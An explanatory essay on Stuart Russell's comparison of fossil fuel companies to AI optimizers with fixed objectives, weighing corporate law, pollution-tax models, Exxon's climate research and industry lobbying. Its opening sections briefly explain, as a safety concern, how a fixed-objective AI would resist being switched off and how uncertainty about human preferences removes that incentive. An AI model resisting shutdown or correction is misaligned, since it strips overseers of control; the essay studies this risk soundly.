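# Stuart Russell's comparison of fossil fuel corporations to machines with fixed objectives

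## Russell's argument and the ideas behind it

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,300 universities use. Since the early 2010s he has argued that the usual way of building AI is a mistake, because people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it whether or not the objective is good. He also argues that the fossil fuel industry already behaves like an AI system with a single goal, profit, and that it has defeated the rest of humanity over climate change.

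Russell's fullest statement of the comparison comes from an interview with John Thornhill of the Financial Times, which the NZ Herald reprinted. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," Russell told Thornhill. People set it up with the fixed objective of maximizing its profit, he said, "and it has won". A fixed objective is a goal that a system is given in advance and pursues without checking whether it is the right one. Russell called the industry "a machine that has human components" and "a sort of a superintelligent entity". He was criticizing shareholder capitalism more broadly. Society, he said, instructed corporations to maximize returns to shareholders and left out other things people want, such as preservation of the environment. The reprint is undated, but its contents suggest about 2019, when Russell was presenting the same ideas in a new book.

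An oil company differs from a machine in that nobody programs it and its employees can resign. Whether Russell's comparison is more than a metaphor depends on what he means by "objective" and "intelligence".

### Fixed objectives and how they fail

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell defines an entity as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, whether or not it is conscious. His example of minimal intelligence is the bacterium *E. coli*, which tends to reach its food by swimming for longer when it senses more glucose and tumbling more when it senses less. By this definition, an industry can count as intelligent, and perhaps as superintelligent, if it achieves its objectives more reliably than its opponents do. However, an industry or a company may not be a single agent. The book raises this problem for corporations, families, tribes and nation-states,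 and treats it as a real difficulty for the theory of rational choice.

Machines have no objectives of their own, so people specify an objective and the machine optimizes it. Russell calls this the standard model. An optimizer here is a system that selects actions by how well they are predicted to achieve its objective. The standard model extends well beyond AI. Control engineers minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize a loss function, and economists design policies to maximize quantities that, in Russell's list, include corporate profit. This mention of corporate profit is the closest the book's opening chapter comes to the fossil fuel comparison.

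The arrangement works well if the objective is right. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had watched a checkers program learn to outplay its author, warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Russell calls this danger the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and the gods granted his wish exactly, so his food, drink and family turned to gold too. An objective like his is misaligned, meaning it differs from what the people affected want. In *Stuart Russell* (2018), an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell said that specifying the full range of human concerns in advance was possible in theory but extremely unlikely in practice.

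An incomplete objective can do harm because optimizers often change things the objective does not mention. Russell argues that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. He gave an example in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. As he recalled it, the researcher Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could run, scored them on the top speed of their center of mass, and got trees a hundred miles tall that fell over.

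A company's choice about pollution can have the same form. Suppose a firm can capture any share *a* of its carbon dioxide, from 0 to 1, and that capturing all of it would cost *c*. If the firm earns *R* before that cost, its profit is *R* − *ca*. For any *c* above zero, however small, profit is highest at *a* = 0. The amount of damage from the emissions does not change this result, because damage is not in the formula. Economists call such damage an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter the firm's profit. The example also shows why Russell says "often" and not "always". If capture cost nothing, profit would be the same at every value of *a*, so maximizing it would not favor the extreme.

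Russell's favorite real example is social media. A platform's algorithm has the objective of getting users to click. It can do this by learning what they like, but it can also do it by changing them, because people with extreme political views click more predictably. Russell admitted to 80,000 Hours that his account was hypothetical, since he had not seen the companies' code. He also described an online argument with Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, who had said that nobody would be stupid enough to put a wrong objective into a powerful machine. Russell offered clicks as a counterexample, and LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using them because they were the wrong objective. Russell reasonably took this as a concession, though it also shows a company noticing a bad objective and replacing it.

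Russell thinks Alan Turing was wrong to suggest, in 1951, that people might manage to stop a misbehaving machine by cutting the power at strategic moments. His argument doesn't assume that the machine has a survival instinct. A robot with the objective of fetching coffee cannot fetch it once it is off; in Russell's words, as 80,000 Hours reports them, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on raises the chance of success for almost any objective, so a sufficiently capable optimizer will select actions that keep it on. This is one form of resistance to correction, which covers any action by a system to stop others from changing its objective, limiting it or switching it off. According to the Future of Life Institute's short guide to his book *Human Compatible*, Russell compares the result to a chess match between humanity and a machine, which humanity would not win. When he says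 that the fossil fuel industry "outwitted" everyone else, he is claiming that such a match has already happened.

### The comparison from 2018 onward

Others had described corporations as artificial agents before Russell did. Boing Boing (2017) attributes the phrase "slow AIs" to the science fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang. Russell first presented the idea as other people's view, saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast that some people argue AI systems have already taken over the world and are called corporations. On this view, corporations are "algorithmic machines" that happen to use people as components, and they optimize quarterly profit. Russell then held corporations primarily responsible for the failure to tackle climate change, but qualified this as one way of thinking about them. He did not single out any industry.

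In the same conversation, however, Russell said that a wrong political idea usually does limited damage because people see it going wrong and are slow and inefficient at carrying it out. He said we should worry when corporations or political systems become extremely efficient. If he is right, the inefficiency of human institutions is a safeguard, and an oil company with committees, lawsuits and staff turnover is a less dangerous optimizer than a fast machine with the same goal.

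In the interview that the NZ Herald reprinted, Russell drops the qualifier "some people argue." He also talks about the fossil fuel industry rather than corporations in general, and says it has won.

By 2020 Russell was telling the story somewhat differently. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentioned "a whole other story about the fossil fuel industry" but did not tell it. He said that the industry is part of a process that is destroying the climate, that people do not actually prefer an Earth that is mostly uninhabitable for centuries, and that collective decision-making often fails in this way. Later he said that climate deniers had told the public not to pay attention, and that they had won. These remarks contain two explanations, that a misaligned optimizer defeated its opponents and that people failed to act together on their own preferences, as they might have failed to do even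 if the industry had kept quiet. Both could be true, but Russell does not say how much each contributed, and the AI comparison depends on the first explaining a good deal of the outcome.

In 2021 Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks. He was the first computer scientist the BBC had chosen for them, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice from the research center he directs at Berkeley. He returned to corporations in the opening lecture. The World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’* summarizes him as saying that people have called corporations "profit-maximising algorithms", but that it is silly to blame them, since "we're the ones who wrote the rules". The summary is sketchy and its publisher has an obvious interest in the subject, but it quotes the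 key phrase directly. It doesn't mention fossil fuels. The blame has shifted since 2018 from corporations that are "destroying the world" to the public that set their terms.

No later statement of the comparison has come to light. Russell's reported remarks of 2025 and 2026 concern the companies that build AI. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Whitworth (2025) reports that Russell described the head of a leading AI company who is frightened of a machine running amok but cannot slow down because rivals would overtake the company. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell accused governments of a "total dereliction of duty" for letting private entities play Russian roulette with everyone on earth (Fortune, 2026). An executive who sees the danger and carries on looks like a human component in a machine. But competition is what stops this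 executive from slowing down, and Russell's remarks about the fossil fuel industry don't mention competition.

### Remedies for machines and for companies

Russell wants to replace fixed-objective machines with ones whose only purpose is to realize human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them mainly from human behavior. The formal version is an assistance game, a problem in game theory in which a human and a machine both aim to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows them directly. The machine therefore learns from the human's choices. If the human orders it to stop, for example, it infers that something it had rated as helpful was not.

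A short calculation shows why such a machine would leave its off switch alone. Suppose it is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, is unknown. Acting immediately has an expected value of E[*U*], and switching itself off has a value of 0. The machine can also defer by proposing the action and letting the human decide. If the human allows the action exactly when *U* is positive, deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. For example, if the action has an 80 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20, acting immediately is worth 4 on average, while deferring is worth 8 because the human blocks the bad case. A machine that is certain of *U* gains nothing by deferring, so it has no incentive to preserve the switch.

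The calculation assumes that the human judges correctly, and mistaken shutdowns would lower the value of deferring. Russell told 80,000 Hours that his principles do not yet guarantee safety. One gap is that the mathematics usually treats a machine's program as separate from the world, whereas a real machine could change its program through its actions in the world.

His remedy for companies, changing the rules, is more conventional. Thornhill's article gives the example of carbon taxes, which put a price on an externality. If the firm would pay a tax *t* for releasing all its carbon dioxide, the earlier formula for profit becomes *R* − *ca* − *t*(1 − *a*). When *t* is greater than *c*, a firm that still maximizes profit will capture all its carbon dioxide instead of none.

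The tax therefore corrects the objective but keeps the standard model. Russell rejects this approach for AI because he doubts that anyone can list in advance everything that matters. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that superintelligent machines would find the loopholes in a loose specification just as tax evaders find them in a badly written law. Russell has also called for a regulator for algorithms like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, but rules take time to develop. He reckons that it took a hundred years to get from the drug disasters of the 19th century to a working approval system.

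### The four premises

Russell has not set the comparison out as a formal argument. Most of it consists of a few sentences in interviews, and he may have meant some of them only as a vivid way of talking. For the fossil fuel industry to count as evidence about AI, though, four things have to be true:

1. A corporation acts as a machine. Its structure and incentives determine what it does, and the private wishes of the people inside it make little difference.
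2. Its objective is fixed and omits things people value. The company pursues profit without asking whether profit is the right goal, and damage to the climate does not enter the calculation.
3. The fossil fuel industry beat the rest of society on climate. It got its way against the interests of most other people, and its own strategy was a large part of the reason.
4. The failure has the same structure as the one Russell expects from AI.

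Someone could accept that companies are machine-like and that profit leaves out things that matter without learning anything new about AI. Long before anyone worried about superintelligence, economists had explained why firms pollute when pollution is free. The claim that the fossil fuel industry outwitted its opponents goes further, but it has to fit the historical record, including what Exxon's own researchers knew. Even if the industry clearly won, the comparison might not extend to AI, because systems trained by present methods may not have fixed objectives of the kind Russell describes.

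## Is a corporation a machine with a fixed objective?

### Companies as agents

Russell and Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers applied this definition to corporations. A company can own property, sign contracts, sue people and make plans to reach its goals. It keeps some of its knowledge in documents and databases, but most of it is in the minds and skills of its staff. Part of its reasoning is a review process in which an employee proposes something and colleagues check it against the company's goals before anyone acts.

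Kuipers limits his claim to large companies, since a tiny firm does whatever its founders want. His main example is Apple, which forced out its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985. He argues that this could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He admits that one could also call it office politics among senior managers, but he thinks such politics is how a company makes a decision, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does. The example shows that Jobs did not control Apple, but it is weaker evidence that Apple had a goal of its own, because a few directors who wanted Jobs gone would have produced the same result.

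Danny Hillis, an inventor and computer scientist, goes further in *Emergences* (2019), arguing that corporations have developed goals that differ from those of their founders, shareholders, employees and customers, and that none of these groups controls them. He relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. In Hillis's version, a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls, and no individual has as many as Google. But people often need much less than complete control. A government can change an oil company's output by setting a single tax rate, even though it cannot direct every decision inside the company.

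In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs" and argued that whatever a company makes, it must bring in revenue, or it will go bust or a bigger company will take it over. Nobody has to intend this goal, because companies that neglect it disappear. Kuipers also appeals to selection, but he thinks it favors companies that protect their wealth and their own survival.

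These writers agree that companies have objectives but disagree about what they are. Russell proposes profit, Stross proposes revenue, Kuipers adds survival, and Hillis doesn't specify the goals. These objectives can conflict. For example, a board that sells the company at a high price makes money for its shareholders but may end the company's existence. Stross attributes the fall in the lifespan of large American companies, from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, mostly to other companies buying them, but the owners of the acquired companies often profited.

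### Employees who refuse

One objection to Russell's comparison is that people make a company's decisions. An engineer can refuse an assignment, leak a report or quit, and a director can vote against the chief executive.

Hillis replies that companies increasingly write their policies into software. An employee could once ignore a rule that was senseless or unkind. Now the computer system often applies the rule, and the employee cannot help the customer even if they want to. Stross compares staff to the cells of a body, which other cells can replace, and adds that companies can dispense with chief executives too. Similarly, Kuipers argues that founders and chief executives keep their jobs only while others see their actions as consistent with the company's goals.

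Replacing staff works well when one person refuses. If a geologist declines to survey a new oil field, the company can hire another. It works less well against a leak, since it does not bring the documents back. Hillis's example also concerns front-line staff, and no software forces a board to approve an oil field. Coded rules therefore constrain the people with the most influence over a company's emissions least. If those people act like parts of a machine, the reason must be their incentives.

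Economists study those incentives as a principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent to act on its behalf, but the agent has its own interests and knows things the principal does not. In a large company, the shareholders are the principal and the managers are the agent. Managers may prefer a bigger company or an easier job to a higher profit, and shareholders can't easily tell whether a bad year was the managers' fault. Shareholders therefore pay managers partly in shares and elect a board to supervise them. The better these arrangements work, the more the company resembles the optimizer in Russell's comparison. But shareholders would not need such arrangements if companies pursued profit automatically.

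### Does the law fix the objective?

Shareholder primacy is the doctrine that a company should be run for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Its best-known defender is the economist Milton Friedman. According to Saylor Academy's business ethics textbook, Friedman tried to show in a 1970 New York Times Magazine essay that large public companies should be about making money, and that they can dismiss the wider duties that advocates of social responsibility want to impose. Elrick and Thies, in a scholarly article on the doctrine, note that the famous line "the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits" appears only once in Friedman's writings, as that essay's headline. In a fuller statement from 1962, he told companies to stay "within the rules of the game" and compete "without deception or fraud". By this standard, an oil company that deceives the public about climate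 change is breaking the rules. Friedman was also recommending how companies should be run, which is not evidence that they are run that way.

Some courts have come close to saying that corporations must pursue a fixed objective, shareholder profit. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), minority shareholders objected when Henry Ford held back dividends to expand his factories and sell cheaper cars. As Kuipers recounts, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. This is almost exactly Russell's second premise. In 2010 a Delaware court applied similar reasoning to the founders of Craigslist, who had protected the company's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay.

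The legal scholar Lynn Stout, whom Kuipers cites, argued in 2007 that law schools should stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford* because it gives a false picture of what directors must do. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors are acting in the company's best interests, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Directors who spend money on workers or the environment can usually say that it will benefit shareholders in the long run. Kuipers suggests that a company with large investments in coastal real estate could justify spending heavily on climate change this way. Even in *Dodge*, the court made Ford pay a dividend but let its expansion go ahead. The clearest exception is when a sale of the company is inevitable, because a 1986 Delaware ruling then requires the board to get shareholders the highest price.

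Stout has the stronger legal argument, but it weakens Russell's premise less than one might expect. The law lets directors protect the climate, but they still answer to the shareholders who elect them, and share-based pay rewards them for a higher share price. If these pressures are what keep companies focused on profit, a law that merely permits directors to consider other goals will change little, because they already have that permission.

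### Why a profit-seeking firm resists a tax

Suppose a firm cares only about profit and can sell as much as it likes at 60 a unit. Its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, is 20 + *q*, where *q* is its output. Each unit also does 30 of damage to outsiders. The firm expands until its marginal cost equals the price, at *q* = 40. Leaving aside fixed costs, its profit is 40*q* − *q*²/2, or 800, and the damage is 1,200. A tax of 30 on each unit makes the firm pay for the damage, so it stops at *q* = 10.

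| | No tax | Tax of 30 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 40 | 10 |
| Firm's profit | 800 | 50 |
| Damage to outsiders | 1,200 | 300 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 300 |

The tax costs the firm 750, so the firm would pay up to 750 to block it. Everyone else gains 1,200, with 900 from reduced damage and 300 from revenue. The net gain to society is 450, but the benefits are thinly spread. If 12,000 people share the 1,200 equally, each receives 0.1, which is hardly enough to justify writing to a legislator. A campaign that cuts the tax's chance of passing by only ten percentage points is worth 75 to the firm, so it can have reason to lobby even if it isn't confident of winning.

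The tax lowers profit, so if the firm can influence whether the tax passes, blocking it becomes one more way to raise profit. The firm resists correction because of its objective alone, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot does, even if nobody at the firm dislikes regulation or wishes anyone harm. In Stross's description, carmakers earn money by selling cars but also lobby for laws that favor cars over buses and trams. Lobbying also depends on a firm's size. In the discussion after Hillis's talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod observed that a small restaurant will not try to control restaurant regulation, whereas a huge chain can. A firm a tenth as large as the one in the example would have only 75 at stake, but persuading a legislature might cost it just as much.

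The firm's resistance has limits that the robot's may lack. Everyone else could pay the firm 750 to accept the tax and still gain 450, if they could organize the payment. A wind power company might gain from the same tax and lobby for it. Companies resist the corrections that cost them money, while Russell's argument about off switches applies to almost any objective.

The example also shows that the fault is in the objective. Without the outside damage, an output of 40 would be best for society as well as for the firm. The psychologist Alison Gopnik made a related point to Hillis, saying that people became healthier on average after industrial corporations and nation-states appeared, and that corporate goals don't necessarily conflict with human ones. Hillis answered that this depends on the balance of power. He is right that power decides who wins a conflict, but in this example the 30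 of unpriced damage creates the conflict.

Shareholders could give the firm a different objective. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that companies should maximize their shareholders' welfare, including their ethical concerns, and not just the market value of their shares. They argued that taking the profits and giving to charity, as a follower of Friedman would advise, fails when a company can prevent harm more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it. If the shareholders in the example care half as much about a unit of outside damage as about a unit of their own money, they would want an output of 25, which gives up 112.5 of profit to avoid 450 of damage. They would struggle to do that much good by donating 112.5.

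Other departures from maximizing profit increase the damage. A manager who wants the largest possible company, and only has to avoid a loss, would produce 80 units and double the damage. Stross's revenue-maximizing company would do the same if it also had to avoid a loss.

### Did oil companies change the objective or only the means?

An oil company that builds wind farms because it expects them to be profitable has changed how it makes money. To show that its objective had also changed, one would need evidence that it knowingly gave up profit for something else. This test is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what a board expected. Without it, though, one could describe any decision as a way to make money, and no evidence could count against Russell's second premise.

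BP's changes of strategy since 2020 can look like changes in its objective. That year its chief executive, Bernard Looney, announced that it would shrink its oil and gas production and invest heavily in low-carbon energy. In 2025 BP reversed course under his successor. According to Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026), the activist hedge fund Elliott Management added to the pressure by taking a stake in February 2025, and Meg O'Neill, who became chief executive in April 2026, inherited a strategy that put oil and gas first and cut spending on renewables. She has since reorganized BP around producing and selling fuels, a change that World Oil's *bp overhauls corporate structure to streamline operations* (2026) links to the aim of stronger shareholder returns.

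Looney may have turned BP toward renewables in 2020 because he cared about the climate, or because he expected them to make more money than they did. The reversal is more informative, because it came when investors were demanding better returns, and BP went back to the business expected to produce them. This is good evidence for Russell's comparison, but it also suggests that BP is a slow and clumsy optimizer, since it took about five years and a change of chief executive to return to its old strategy.

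In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the company's board with the support of much larger investors. The fund argued that Exxon had earned poor returns and was unprepared for a world that would use less oil, so its campaign was mainly about how Exxon should pursue profit. Some of its supporters had a broader interest, because a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies bears part of the damage that Exxon's accounts leave out. Such a fund may prefer a lower profit at Exxon if that protects the rest of its portfolio. The new directors did not turn Exxon away from oil. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* quotes Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, telling a White House meeting that the company's product would be in demand for "many, many, many decades to come".

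Denmark's Ørsted made the change that BP abandoned. Under its old name, DONG Energy, it burned coal and produced oil and gas. It built a large offshore wind business and sold its oil and gas fields in 2017. The Danish state owned a majority of its shares throughout, which may have made the company more willing to wait for returns, but public subsidies also made offshore wind a reasonable business. The change is therefore better evidence that governments can redirect a profit-seeking company than that Ørsted stopped seeking profit.

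The business has since become much harder. Østergaard, Rasmussen and Nørgaard (2026) recall in *Ørsted-topchef efter skuffende resultat* that President Trump undermined two of Ørsted's advanced wind projects on the American east coast in 2025, and the company had to raise an enormous amount of new capital. Raun and Gelbjerg-Hansen (2026) report in *Ørsted leverer bedre end ventet trods fortsat underskud* that it lost 1.4 billion kroner before tax in the third quarter of 2026, less than the 2.5 billion analysts had expected. Ørsted has stayed in wind, but unlike BP it had no oil fields to go back to.

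### State-owned producers

Private shareholders do not own most of the industry. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement to the companies that produced them, including the emissions when customers burn the fuel. State-owned companies accounted for 53 to 54 percent of the world total in 2024, and investor-owned companies for 23.7 percent. The ten largest emitters were all state-owned, led by Saudi Aramco and Coal India. State-controlled producers as a whole have emitted more than investor-owned ones since the 1950s. The state share of oil may keep growing. In allAfrica's *National Oil Companies Must Lead Global Shift Away From Fossil Fuels* (2026), Amir Shafaie of the Natural Resource Governance Institute puts it at 54 percent of production in 2025 and, on current trends, around 62 percent of oil and gas by 2050.

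Governments want more than profit from state-owned fossil fuel companies. They may also want the companies to fund public services, create jobs or keep electricity cheap, and they can change these goals. Yet this has not made the companies cleaner. InfluenceMap found that 54 percent of state-owned companies increased their emissions between 2023 and 2024, while 57 percent of investor-owned companies cut theirs. Part of the difference could come from investor-owned companies selling fields to other producers, which transfers emissions without preventing them.

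State ownership does not guarantee a common strategy either. The Norwegian state holds a majority stake in Equinor, which owns 10 percent of Ørsted. In June 2026, Equinor announced that it would increase oil and gas production and drop a renewable energy target, according to *Ørsted-storaktionær dropper mål for vedvarende energi* (Veile, 2026).

The tax example suggests why a government might let its own company pollute. If the state owns the firm, it collects 800 without the tax and 350 with it, in profit and tax revenue combined. The tax costs the state 450 and prevents 900 of damage. A government that cares only about its own citizens will impose this tax if more than half of the damage falls on them. With carbon dioxide, most of the damage falls on other countries. So it is perhaps unsurprising that 17 of the 20 largest emitters in 2024 belonged to countries that opposed, at the 2025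 UN climate summit, a plan to phase out fossil fuels, as Inside Climate News reports.

Russell could widen his comparison to cover any objective that leaves out harm to foreigners. But his original target was shareholder capitalism, and companies with private shareholders produce less than a quarter of the emissions.

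## Did the fossil fuel industry outmanoeuvre everyone else?

Russell's third premise is that the fossil fuel industry knew its products would warm the planet, worked to delay climate policy, and caused much of the delay. Documents establish the first two claims fairly well. The third is much harder to establish, and Russell's comparison depends on it, because a company that merely benefits from other people's inaction has not outwitted anyone.

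### What the companies knew

In *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming* (2018), the historian Benjamin Franta describes a 1959 symposium in New York that the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association of US oil and gas companies, helped organize. The physicist Edward Teller told the audience that carbon dioxide from burning fuel would warm the planet and could melt enough ice to submerge the city. In 1968, consultants hired by the institute reported that significant temperature changes were almost certain by 2000.

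By the late 1970s Exxon had its own scientists working on global warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every projection they could find in the company's documents from 1977 to 2003 and compared each with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of them with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside work.

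Ten of the 16 projections matched the observed rate of warming within the margin of error. A projection can also fail because people emitted more or less carbon dioxide than expected, so the researchers repeated the test on warming per unit of extra heat trapped, and 12 passed. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent academic and government projections of the period.

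This test is lenient toward vague projections because observations easily fall within wide error bars. The skill score is a stricter measure. It divides the projection's typical error by the error from assuming no warming, then subtracts the result from 1. If the planet warmed steadily by 0.20°C per decade and a model had predicted 0.15°C, the model would score 75 percent. The models that Exxon's scientists ran averaged 72 percent for temperature over time. The three scenarios that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

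These scores were available only in hindsight. Exxon's confidential 1982 briefing on the greenhouse effect circulated widely among the company's management. Although a manager who read it could not have known that its main projection would later score 82 percent, they would have learned that Exxon's own experts expected substantial warming.

Governments had heard much the same. Exxon's scientists published some of their work, and in 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C. Any advantage Exxon gained over the rest of society therefore came from what it told other people, not from knowing more about the climate.

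### The campaign against climate policy

When journalists reported in 2015 that Exxon had long understood the risks and denied them in public, the company called the allegations "deliberately cherry-picked" and invited people to read the documents for themselves. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, historians of science then at Harvard, quote this challenge in *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*, an op-ed on the university's website, and say they accepted it.

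*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 documents, including internal papers, scientific publications and advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion pieces) in The New York Times. About 80 percent of the internal documents and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change is real and human-caused. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, and 81 percent expressed doubt. In 24 documents, ExxonMobil discussed the risk that climate policy would leave it with oil and gas it could not sell, but it never did so in an advertorial.

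ExxonMobil published a reply in the same journal in 2020. Its best objection was that the study had treated two companies as one. Mobil had paid for the advertorials of the 1990s, while most of the internal documents came from Exxon, and the two were competitors until they merged in 1999. A disagreement between them would not show that either company had contradicted itself. The researchers answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* and in a longer addendum. They added documents and argued that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research before the merger, that Exxon had also spread doubt, and that the merged company continued to do so.

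The objection weakens the simple contrast between 80 and 12 percent, but it does not apply to statements made after 1999. In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet support reasonable predictions about the climate. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still described the main causes of climate change as uncertain. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, as both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, which Supran and colleagues disclose. Their involvement matters more for judging the tone of an advertisement than for comparing a projection with measured temperatures.

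In 1989, oil, coal, car and electricity companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. Its scientific advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basis of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". The draft also rejected the main theories of climate skeptics, but the coalition's operating committee told the advisers to remove that part. The coalition continued to question the science in public. BP left in 1997 and Shell in 1998, and the coalition had closed by 2002.

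In April 1998 a group that included staff from Exxon, Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to recruit scientists, brief journalists and supply schools with material. The plan defined "victory" partly as average citizens recognizing uncertainties in climate science. The New York Times obtained the draft that same month, and industry representatives said that nobody had formally approved it. The draft is therefore good evidence of the group's aims but does little to show whether it achieved them.

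The campaign used economics as well as doubt about the science. In *Weaponizing economics* (2022), Franta traces the work of a small group of economic consultants whom the petroleum industry paid from the 1990s to the 2010s to estimate the cost of climate policies. Their models exaggerated the costs and left out the benefits, and politicians and newspapers often presented the results as independent. In the earlier example of a pollution tax, a study of this kind would report the firm's loss of 750 and omit everyone else's gain of 1,200.

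In *The climate lobby* (2018), the sociologist Robert Brulle found that organisations spent about $2.1 billion lobbying Congress over climate change from 2000 to 2016. Fossil fuel companies spent about $370 million, roughly three times as much as environmental groups and renewable energy companies combined. Electric utilities spent more than either group, about $550 million. Together, utilities, fossil fuel companies and carmakers outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by around ten to one. But lobbying disclosures show only the amount and the issue, not which side a company took, and some utilities wanted a climate law.

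### Did the campaign cause the delay?

In July 1997, a few months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Kyoto set limits only for richer countries. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, where ratification needed a two-thirds majority. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

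The Global Climate Coalition had lobbied for this outcome, and its members backed an advertising campaign, reported to cost $13 million, that criticised the treaty for not being global. In notes for a 2001 meeting with the coalition, State Department officials credited it with influencing Bush's decision, though they may have been flattering it. The treaty also had other opponents. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, objected to the exemption for developing countries too. Some senators who wanted a treaty, such as John Kerry, voted for the resolution, so the 95 to 0 vote overstates the opposition. But supporters would have needed 67 votes for an agreement that left out China, and they would probably have fallen short even without the coalition.

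The industry had a better chance of being decisive in 2009 and 2010. The House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have created a cap-and-trade system, which sets a falling limit on total emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying by both sides combined lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent. They tracked the bill's chances on a prediction market, used share prices to work out which companies stood to gain or lose from it, and matched these with lobbying records.

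That estimate raises the chance of failure from 45 to 58 percent. If lobbying never saved a bill that would otherwise have failed, it was decisive in 13 of every 58 failures, or about 22 percent. On these numbers, the bill would probably have failed without the lobbying. Unemployment was near 10 percent, and a long fight over health care was taking up the Senate's time. However, the calculation leaves out advertising, campaign donations and two decades of organized efforts to spread doubt about climate change, which may have lowered the bill's 55 percent chance of passing before the lobbying over it began. It also includes lobbying by companies that produce no fossil fuels.

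The oil companies also did not act as one. BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell had joined a coalition with environmental groups that called for cap-and-trade, while the American Petroleum Institute, to which all three belonged, organized rallies against the bill. BP and ConocoPhillips left the coalition in February 2010. The companies may have been hedging, as a single clever strategist would, but they could equally have disagreed about which law would cost them least.

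The bill's defeat made a fairly small difference to emissions at first. The bill aimed to cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. Without it, carbon dioxide from American energy use had still fallen by about 14 percent by 2019, largely because cheap shale gas replaced coal. The greater loss comes later, because the bill aimed for a cut of 83 percent by 2050.

### Other explanations

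People wanted cheap energy, and fossil fuels provided it. Two referendums in Washington State help to separate the effect of that demand from the industry's influence. In 2016 voters rejected a carbon tax by 59 to 41 percent, although oil companies spent little against it. In 2018 opponents, mostly oil companies, spent more than $31 million to defeat a carbon fee, and it lost by 57 to 43 percent. The two measures would have used their revenue differently, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that oil money turned majority support into defeat. In 2024, however, 62 percent of voters supported a carbon price when they chose to keep a cap-and-trade system that the state legislature had already enacted.

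The history of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, also suggests that costs matter. Their manufacturers questioned the science and lobbied against limits, much as oil companies did later. But in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits, and governments agreed on them the next year. DuPont was developing substitutes that it could sell to the same customers, whereas oil companies had nothing comparable to sell in 1997.

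Countries also have reason to leave emissions cuts to others. Suppose avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, split equally among ten countries. A country that cuts a tonne alone pays $50 and gains $20. If all ten cut a tonne, each pays $50 and gains $200. Each government might therefore wait for the others even if no company lobbied it. But in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that governments have adopted and abandoned climate policies mainly because of conflicts between groups at home, with little regard for whether other countries were doing their share.

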